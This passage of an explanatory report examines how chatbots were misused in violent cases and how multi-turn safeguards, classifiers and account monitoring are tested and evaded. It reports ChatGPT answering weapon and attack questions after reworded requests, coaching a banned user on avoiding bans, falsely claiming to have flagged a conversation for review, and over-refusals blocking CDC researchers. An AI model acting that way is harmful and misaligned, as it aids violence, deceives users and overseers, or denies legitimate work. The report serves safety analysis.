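If the tutor argument is right, people who converse more with a model should do better. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial, so nearly all of them must have had long exchanges. Those who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so a real benefit remains possible. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because people may turn to a chatbot more often when their work is going badly.

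Both groups, however, named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description. Over the weeks, participants with access to models grew less convinced that the models were useful.

The computer study gives stronger reason to doubt that more conversation means more help. Models working alone, with a single prompt per question on most of the problem sets, often scored higher than novices who could question several models for hours. The novices could have copied each question into the chat and submitted the reply, but they evidently lost some of the models' accuracy by asking poorly or rejecting correct answers.

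Hong and colleagues counted prompts and text, and Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' provisional answers at intervals and classified how they worked with the models. None of the trials assigned people to different numbers of turns or compared open conversation with single answers. A trial could test this by adding a third group that can ask the model anything but must start a new chat for every question. Comparing that group with people who had full conversations would show whether the benefit comes from the information alone or also from the follow-up turns.

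## Real users and real cases

The volunteers in uplift trials did not want to harm anyone. Evidence about people who may have wanted to harm others comes from company records, leaked chats and court filings, and most of it became public through journalists.

### Questions about poisons and pathogens

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, citing sources that included current and former employees of AI companies. According to OpenAI, most of the questions concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

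The questions came as OpenAI's models were becoming more capable. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that in the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic replies after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Blocking that research would be a real harm, but it doesn't change how dangerous the model is, so only better evidence about the model could justify a lower rating.

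The problem extended beyond one company. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Herald Business's *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, someone with only high-school biology could have followed some of ChatGPT's answers.

Even a "deadly accurate" answer may help a novice very little, since most of the novices in Active Site's trial who started with the right DNA and the right method still failed. Poisons usually threaten fewer people than viruses, but they may take fewer steps to make, so an accurate answer could take a beginner further. The Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* describes a user who got a detailed explanation of how to make the toxin ricin and then reportedly referred to killing his parents. Two murders would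 fall far below every threshold for catastrophe, but most people would still consider the reply harmful.

According to the same article, the *Journal* couldn't establish whether users wanted to make weapons or were testing the chatbot's limits. The count includes only users whose questions OpenAI noticed, so it may miss people who spread a request over innocent-looking messages. It also doesn't show how many of the counted users were refused, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

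OpenAI banned the accounts but reportedly didn't inform the police. The company told the *Journal* that its safety measures have become "significantly stronger".

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025 while searching for violence-related use. The company banned the account but did not tell Canadian police.

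She soon opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after her name became public.

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (Mother Jones, 2026). The magazine's reporter reviewed material from the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoke to three anonymous sources. The shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and it gave her advice on avoiding another. Over the next eight months she discussed firearms, homemade explosives and becoming a notorious killer. ChatGPT sometimes refused at first, then answered when she repeated or reworded the request. One of these answers, in August 2025, described how well a particular gun would suit an attack in a crowded building and estimated the casualties. On the day of the shooting she asked about the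 timing of earlier school shootings, and ChatGPT replied with published research and well-known cases.

A second *Mother Jones* report followed in November. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed, and later advised her on improving it.

If the quotations are accurate, several of these replies would probably count as catastrophic responses under Wang and colleagues' definition, with a school shooting as the harmful target. They also show that persistence can draw out such replies outside a laboratory. Li and colleagues gained little by rephrasing refused requests, but they stopped after ten tries, and a user can make far more in eight months.

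The quotations still need confirmation. OpenAI hasn't responded to questions about them, and paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that *Mother Jones* doesn't identify its sources. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could check them, since OpenAI gave it the chat logs after the shooting. The RCMP's investigation was still open in September. *Mother Jones* also reports that the attacker seems to have used some tactics she had discussed with ChatGPT, but it bases this on anonymous accounts of the shooting.

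OpenAI and British Columbia disagree about what OpenAI's staff concluded in June 2025. The company says it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" on the first account. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province alleges that the employees who reviewed the chats found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, and that OpenAI's leaders declined. Both versions could be true if the leaders applied a stricter test than the reviewers.

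British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* lists the claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, make ChatGPT safer and hand over the chats, which the company has refused to show provincial officials. Victims and their families have filed another 37 suits, and OpenAI denies their allegations. The provincial government has since lost an election, and in November its departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue the case.

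One of the province's objections is that OpenAI's Model Spec told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intentions before deciding whether to refuse. That rule is sensible for an isolated question about guns, since most people who ask one are harmless, but it is much harder to defend when the user has just described being banned for discussing a mass shooting.

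### Florida State University

In another case, a gunman opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025. *Mother Jones* obtained the 20-year-old defendant's conversations with ChatGPT and reports that the chatbot gave him detailed advice on releasing his weapon's safety catch less than three minutes before the shooting began. In the preceding months, he had written to ChatGPT about his loneliness, and the logs show that he was suicidal.

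By the usual standard, this reply gave him almost no uplift, because any gun manual explains a safety catch. But that standard assumes people have plenty of time to find things out. Someone who is about to attack and can't work his gun needs the answer at once, and a trivial fact might then matter more than pages of planning. We can't tell from the log whether he would have found the answer some other way in those three minutes.

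OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed was the suspect's, and gave the information to the police. Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company a year later and sued it in June 2026. In September the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT was responsible, which it described as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

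Survivors and relatives have also sued. One survivor's suit names more than a dozen companies affiliated with OpenAI (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

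*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that by late November, the plaintiffs had amended several of the suits and OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them. These motions concern whether the law allows such claims, so a ruling for or against OpenAI would not show whether ChatGPT made a difference to the shooting.

### Las Vegas, Finland and Boko Haram

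Mother Jones lists two other attacks whose perpetrators allegedly used ChatGPT to dwell on grievances and plan violence. In January 2025, a 37-year-old military veteran set off a bomb in a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, killing only himself. In Finland, a teenager stabbed people at a school. The alleged uses range from asking for technical help to complaining about other people, and only providing technical help would fit the definition of a catastrophic response.

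Only one case involves an organised armed group. Pearl cites a *New York Times* report that members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping. After much practice, they reportedly used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl says a good book on motocross would probably have helped as much.

He is probably right about the uplift. But the case is difficult for safeguards because thousands of hobbyists might ask the same question, and no sensible developer would train a model to refuse it. Unless the users mentioned an attack somewhere in the conversation, even a model that weighed every earlier message would have had no evidence of their intent. The Decoder also mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and jailbreaking them where necessary. Use alone isn't evidence of uplift, since members presumably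 use chatbots for translation and paperwork too.

### What a chat log can't settle

These cases became public because people died or because somebody leaked company records. When a model refuses and the user gives up, there is usually no victim, lawsuit or news story. Known cases therefore include many of the safeguards' failures and almost none of their successes, whatever the true ratio. They may also leave out some failures, such as when an attacker used a chatbot and then deleted the conversation.

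An attacker's use of a chatbot before a crime does not show that the chatbot contributed to it. If 60% of people of an attacker's age use chatbots, then about 60 of every 100 attackers would have used one even if chatbots had no effect on violence. To show an effect, a researcher would have to find that attackers used chatbots more than similar people who were also angry and armed but never attacked anyone. Even then, the difference could arise because people who are already planning violence seek out a chatbot to discuss it.

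The Tumbler Ridge case shows how hard it is to separate a chatbot's influence from a user's existing fixation. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* describes the shooter's fixation. It could have led her to ask ChatGPT about weapons, or ChatGPT could have made it worse. OpenAI had banned her for violent scenarios before she opened a second account, so the replies on that account can't have started her interest in mass shootings. They could still have sustained it or made an attack easier to plan.

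A chat log is more informative when it shows a user's plan changing after a reply. If a user intends to do one thing, receives a suggestion and then does something else, the reply probably made some difference. The police could look for such changes in the Tumbler Ridge chats, because they have both the logs and the evidence from the school.

Threat assessment specialists, who try to identify potential attackers and intervene, have seen some cases that never became news. Several told Mother Jones that chatbots seem to have accelerated violent thinking among troubled users, partly through human-like engagement. Their cases include people who were stopped before any violence occurred, so the sample is a little less biased than a list of shootings, but it is still limited to people who worried someone enough to be referred.

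The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims allege that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation". If they are right, measuring uplift misses part of the danger, because constant encouragement could make a person more willing to attack without teaching him anything. No experiment has tested whether it does, and it is hard to see how researchers could run one ethically.

### Long conversations outside the laboratory

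In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. Herald Business reports that the company discovered ChatGPT could stop following its guidelines during extended conversations. Companies seldom volunteer weaknesses in their own products, which makes the admission somewhat more credible, and it fits the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured in smaller models. But the admission doesn't include a failure rate or the conversation length at which the safeguards weaken.

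The longest conversation analysed in public concerns a different kind of harm. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT led a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025) examined the transcript, with Brooks's permission, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. The transcript is more than a million words long, or over 30,000 words a day.

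Adler looked at ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged them. This suggests that software can recognise this kind of trouble from the text, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag during the conversation.

At the end of the conversation, Brooks realised that he had been misled and asked ChatGPT to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for urgent human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. When Brooks wrote to the company's support team instead, he got replies about changing the name ChatGPT used for him and about checking its answers. For several emails, the support staff did not pass his report on to anyone who could act on it.

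The Brooks case is evidence about catastrophic responses only by analogy. Brooks wasn't trying to extract anything, and a safeguard that fails to interrupt a delusion may still block instructions for a weapon. It is also unclear whether the conversation's length caused the failure. The conversation could have become so long because it had gone wrong, since a user who believes he is saving the world will keep writing.

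Safeguards can also fail without a very long conversation. In April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the *Mother Jones* reporter simulated planning a mass shooting with ChatGPT. In his first attempt, the safeguards appeared to hold after his questions raised suspicion. He then started again with a new account, and *Mother Jones* reports that ChatGPT gave him extensive advice in a conversation of about 20 minutes before it stopped cooperating. This fits the idea that a refusal in the conversation history makes further refusals more likely, and that starting a new conversation removes this protection. But with only one attempt of each kind, the difference could equally be due to chance.

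### When a company should tell the police

When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, its rule was to tell the police about a conversation only if it found an imminent and credible risk of harm. That rule works well when a user names a place and a date, but badly when the user reveals a plan in fragments over many conversations or never mentions the date because the chatbot doesn't need to know it.

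After the shooting, OpenAI changed its criteria for reporting users to police. It told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter on 26 February 2026 that a user can now meet the criteria without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. OpenAI said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June 2025. Altman later apologised for the failure to alert police. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

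Solomon wanted the change to apply to old cases too. In March he asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The *Journal*'s findings in July made the request look reasonable, because they suggested that OpenAI had handled hundreds of questions about poisons and pathogens with bans alone.

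A ban by itself can make matters worse, because a dangerous user learns from it that the company has noticed and can return with a new account and more caution. The police can visit a person, look into weapons and involve a doctor, none of which a software company can do. British Columbia argues in its suit that a single call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. That is possible but uncertain, since nobody knows what officers would have found or been allowed to do eight months earlier.

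The main objection to wider reporting is privacy. People tell chatbots about anger, fantasies and despair that they hide from everyone else, and OpenAI defended its decision by citing the attacker's privacy. British Columbia replies that OpenAI's own privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. That answers the legal objection, at least for Canada, but a practical one remains. If users expect to be reported to the police, some of those most in need of help may stop mentioning violent thoughts to a system that could direct them to a crisis line.

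A rough calculation strengthens this objection. Suppose 700 of 700 million users, or one in a million, are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 attackers and about 700,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then recognised every attacker and cleared 99% of the innocent people, the police would still receive about 7,630 reports, and about one in 12 would concern an actual attacker. Real reviewers would do worse, and each mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or a distressed teenager.

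One in 12 may still be an acceptable rate if a report leads to a quiet check by trained people, but not if it leads to a raid. The best threshold therefore depends on how the police respond to a report, which a company can't control. That seems a good reason for governments to set the rules with police and health services instead of leaving each company to set its own.

In the United States, companies still make most of these decisions themselves. Federal law doesn't generally require them to report users who ask about weapons, and the companies argue that this flexibility lets them respond to threats without disrupting legitimate work. Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων* reports that members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills that would require AI companies to report signs that users are seeking information on weapons of mass destruction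 or pose other serious threats. A requirement limited to these weapons would cover the pathogen questions but might miss a school shooting, the kind of case in which people have died.

Canada's debate has gone further towards liability. Its government threatened in February to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, and Sharma has asked for amendments to the Criminal Code that would make AI companies answerable for crimes arising from their technology. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, told the Canadian Press that a reform could cover recklessness or wilful blindness about what a program could do. A company at risk of such a charge would have a strong incentive to report too much, because a needless report would do it little harm and a missed attacker might lead to a prosecution.

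Neither approach works when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because there is no account to ban and no company sees the conversation to report it to the police. Pearl notes that techniques already exist for removing a model's tendency to refuse, and that makers of cheaper models can copy abilities from the most advanced ones.

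## Tests of safeguards that follow the whole conversation

A safeguard can prevent a catastrophic response only if the text it reads contains some sign of the danger. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of observation. At the turn level, a safeguard reads the current message or reply. At the session level, it reads the full history of one conversation. At the cross-session level, it examines several linked conversations together. Wider observation gives a safeguard more evidence but requires more computing, and observing several conversations also intrudes more on the user's privacy.

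### What a single message can't show

A filter that reads one message at a time must treat identical messages the same way. "And how much of that?" could be the last step towards the bakery's secret recipe in one conversation and a question about icing sugar in another, but the filter has to block both or pass both. Better training won't fix this, because the filter doesn't receive the earlier messages that distinguish the two cases.

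Often a message contains some evidence, but too little to act on. Suppose the bakery scores each message from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggests an attempt to get the recipe, and blocks any message that scores 5 or more. A customer sends six messages scoring 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The filter passes all of them, although together they total 14 and are far more suspicious than a single message that scores 3.

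A plain total would be unfair to talkative customers, since a harmless chat that scores 1 per message also reaches 14 eventually. The bakery can avoid this by letting old scores fade. If $r_i$ is the score of message $i$, the running score might be

$$S_i = 0.8\,S_{i-1} + r_i$$

with an alarm at 8.

| Turn | Score of the message | Running score | Running score if every message scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
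| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 9.5 | 3.7 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth turn, while the harmless chat's score never goes above 5, however long the chat lasts. But fading can also make something important the customer wrote 50 turns ago count for almost nothing.

Li and colleagues point out that a monitor that follows the whole conversation can update its assessment as each turn arrives. They want tests to measure how early and how steadily it reacts, as well as whether it is right. An alarm at the fifth turn comes too late to block a harmful answer in the fourth reply.

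### Safety training on conversations

The model already reads the whole conversation, so the most direct remedy is to train it to refuse a dangerous request that follows several innocent-looking turns. Developers can write examples of such conversations and reward the model for refusing when the dangerous request comes. They also need matching conversations that begin the same way but end harmlessly, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse whenever a chat gets long.

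The main difficulty is covering the range of possible attacks. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *THRD* that retraining on a fixed set of examples can't easily cover attacks that combine turns in new ways and adapt to the model's replies. More than half of multi-turn attempts got past the circuit-breaker defence, which fits this argument. But that defence was trained on single exchanges, so the result doesn't show how much multi-turn examples would have helped.

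OpenAI says new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra refuse forbidden cyber requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large, but the comparison is between two different models and covers cyber jailbreaks in general. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on single exchanges and the other on a similar amount of full conversation, and then test both with an attack method not used in training either copy.

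### Classifiers that read the exchange

Training makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so developers also put separate classifiers around the model. The best-documented ones are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Language models use the rules to write example requests and replies, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples.

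In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version, whose training data included automatically generated multi-turn attacks. One classifier screened the user's input, and another screened the reply as the model generated it and could stop it partway.

The researchers tested a prototype by red teaming, which means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. A novice would need many correct answers to make progress, so a universal jailbreak is much more useful than a trick that works once. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got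 answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

That prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. A more practical version, which covered chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. A bug bounty on this first generation still turned up one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

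The first version could also miss disguised harmful replies, because its second classifier saw the reply without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found weaknesses in it less often, but it took 50% more computing power to run.

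The researchers then cut the cost in two steps. First they put a small classifier in front, which screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Later they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal representations:

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers the model has computed while processing the text, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model has to compute $\psi$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and for that traffic the system based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

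| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result here. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave out such a classifier.

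The final system is likely harder to beat than the first design, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the counts of weaknesses found don't establish it. If the final system were no better, 198,000 attempts would find three or four high-risk weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the target questions and bounties over time.

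The counts also leave out smaller failures. An attack counts as high-risk only if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so an attack that got two answers would not appear in the table. This threshold is a sensible measure of help for a novice with a long project, but under Wang and colleagues' definition, one revealing reply is already a catastrophic response.

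No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous version either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system's result therefore depends partly on who tested it.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, however, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Measured against that version, the drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

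Disguising a question to get past a filter can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising techniques to ordinary science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Such a drop would hinder an attacker who needs a long series of correct answers. But the gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that someone may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

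### A running score in practice

THRD, the framework from Ma and colleagues, resembles the bakery's running score and requires no retraining. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5, which gives $R$. Further checks ask whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent and whether the last reply could help someone do harm. The score for the new turn is

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha h^2 + \beta r^2}$$

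where $h$ and $r$ are zero if the history and the last reply looked safe and a fixed positive number if they didn't, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Suppose the fixed number is 2 and both weights are 1. A message rated 2 scores 2 after a clean history, but about 4.1 if both earlier checks raised concerns. The bracket shrinks as $R$ rises, because a plainly dangerous message needs no support from the history. THRD adds a penalty when the score hasn't fallen for three turns in a row, then replies normally, replies with restrictions, or refuses.

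Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, against two automated multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest. With GPT-4o as judge, the attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD.

Ma and colleagues also compared THRD with two older defences designed for single prompts, which they applied afresh at every turn. These defences held Tempest's success rate to between 2.4% and 6.7%, so some multi-turn attacks can evidently be detected from single messages. X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating AI agents to plan the conversation, still succeeded 17.5% to 86.2% of the time. The older defences differ from THRD in more than how much of the conversation they read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the whole conversation. But Ma and colleagues also found that over 70% of multi-turn attacks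 became detectable only at the second turn or later.

THRD is weaker against catastrophic responses because it checks each reply after the user has received it and applies the result to the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack, and that checking replies before sending them would add overhead. That reasoning may hold for attacks that need many replies, but not for those that need only one.

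Once THRD refuses a request, it refuses everything for the rest of the conversation. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, it raised the refusal rate by only 2.8 percentage points on each model, to 12.4% and 18.8%. The harm could be much greater in long conversations. If a system had an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing each harmless turn, it would shut down 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. A programmer who asked how to "kill" a process might have to start again, because this sort of wording caused false alarms in the tests.

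### Why gradient detection fails in dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja et al., 2026) tested GradSafe, a detector that other researchers developed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's prompt with a word of agreement such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that agreement more likely. Dangerous prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so a new prompt is suspicious if its gradient is close to theirs. To cover dialogue, Sheta and colleagues ran the detector on groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

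The measure of success was ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The attacks were the 537 human-written conversations in the MHJ dataset. With three messages at a time, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.98 against harmless conversations written by an AI model and 0.76 against 2,000 real ones.

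The alarm threshold failed even more badly. The researchers set it on the artificial conversations, where it wrongly flagged about 9%, but it flagged 91% of the real ones. Although some of the real conversations contained jailbreak text that the researchers deliberately left in, a filter that stops nine in ten conversations is useless. Real people role-play, argue and ask about sensitive subjects, and artificial conversations contain little of this.

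The detector did worse with more context, scoring 0.81 on one message at a time and 0.74 on all the user's messages together, probably because harmless text dilutes the signal from the dangerous part. On a Qwen model, the full history worked best, but every setting was close to chance. On 149 successful attacks by an automated method that escalates gradually, the three-message score was 0.31, which means the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats.

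These results do not rule out effective session-level detection. The detector that Sheta and colleagues tested reads only the user's messages so that it can act before the model writes anything, but in a gradual attack the harmful content typically appears in the replies. Anthropic's probe, like that detector, uses the model's internal signals, but it also reads the replies, and Anthropic measured its refusal rate on real traffic. A detector's performance seems to depend more on what it reads, and on what its developers treat as a normal conversation, than on how much text it gets.

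### What current system cards report

Developers now test conversations separately from single prompts. A system card from Anthropic has separate sections for single harmful requests, single harmless requests and multi-turn testing. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a "highly multiturn" benchmark and used another model to check the output for policy violations. OpenAI warned that scores would be lower than on its standard test because it had deliberately made the benchmark harder.

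OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human attackers, with fewer needless refusals. The improvement extends to cases where the danger comes from the context. Those cases are the right ones to test, but a model can do better than its predecessor and still fail often.

Anthropic (2026) reports how Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model of October 2026, handles requests that break the company's election rules, such as spreading false information about how to vote. Another AI model plays a user who keeps trying over several messages, following instructions from Anthropic's policy experts. Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 99% of conversations through the company's developer service and 98% on its public website, compared with 93% and 87% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

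The scoring is strict, since one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. The test also finds failures that the single-turn test misses, as Haiku 5.5 handled all 300 single harmful requests safely. But election abuse is a very different subject from weapons, and a model may behave differently when asked about a pathogen.

Outside tests are less reassuring. According to Digital Trends, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the *Journal* that nothing can completely protect a model from a persistent enough user. Her claim is plausible, but the number of turns in the successful attempts doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

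### Watching accounts over time

A session-level monitor can miss a harmful aim spread across several sessions, just as a single-message filter can miss one spread across several messages. If the bakery's customer asks about flour on Monday, ovens on Wednesday and fillings on Friday, each conversation can look innocent. Li and colleagues conclude that only a safeguard that links the sessions can reliably detect a harmful aim that someone has divided among them.

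OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations, and that it is more cautious with accounts it has assessed as higher risk. It also looks for abuse after replies have been sent. This slower check can examine far more material than one that has to approve a reply within a second, but it can't recover what the user has already copied.

There is little good public evidence on how well account monitoring works. Li and colleagues tested attacks within one conversation but found no implementations of divided attacks suited to controlled tests, so their conclusion about linking sessions is based on argument rather than experiment. The known cases are mostly discouraging. One company suspended a GAO investigator only after the testing was over, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after her ban.

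A company could run a proper test by giving outside testers ordinary accounts for several weeks. Some testers would split a dangerous project into smaller requests, and others would do the same with a similar but legitimate project. The company would record how much help the testers with dangerous projects got before it acted, how many testers with legitimate projects it banned by mistake, and how many banned testers managed to return. Even a perfect result would apply only to that company's products, since no developer can see what the same person asks a rival's chatbot.

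Account monitoring also requires a record of what people have asked. A company that links a user's conversations for safety will hold details of their illnesses, quarrels and politics as well. Linking is easiest to justify after a session has raised suspicion, and hardest to justify for the vast majority of accounts, where no session ever does.

### False refusals and trusted access

Digital Trends reported that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The account is second-hand and does not establish whether the restrictions harmed the response to the outbreak. Such interference is plausible, though, because someone studying how a virus spreads and someone hoping to spread it may ask the same questions early in a conversation.

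Filters can block far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 54 would be correct. Catching every dangerous conversation would stop only five more. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the filter would block about 38,000 harmless conversations.

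The 0.05% average also doesn't show which users get blocked. Suppose 20,000 of those conversations are legitimate biology research, and 2,000 of the 5,000 mistakes fall on them. The filter would then block one in ten of these research conversations, while most users would never notice it.

Companies differ in how tightly they restrict their models' answers about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High capability in biology. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models on the same test refuse over 90%. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse many biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. Anthropic has been more restrictive with Claude Opus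 5.5, whose safeguards also limit biology research capabilities with both good and harmful uses.

Better models can partly ease the conflict between refusing forbidden requests and helping with allowed ones. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 two sets of 61 security tasks, one forbidden and one sensitive but allowed, without the extra safeguards in its products. The model refused 84.3% of the forbidden tasks and helped with 98.9% of the allowed ones. Haiku 4.5 did worse on both, at 66.6% and 88.7%. But however good its judgement, a model can't tell apart two users who send identical messages for different reasons.

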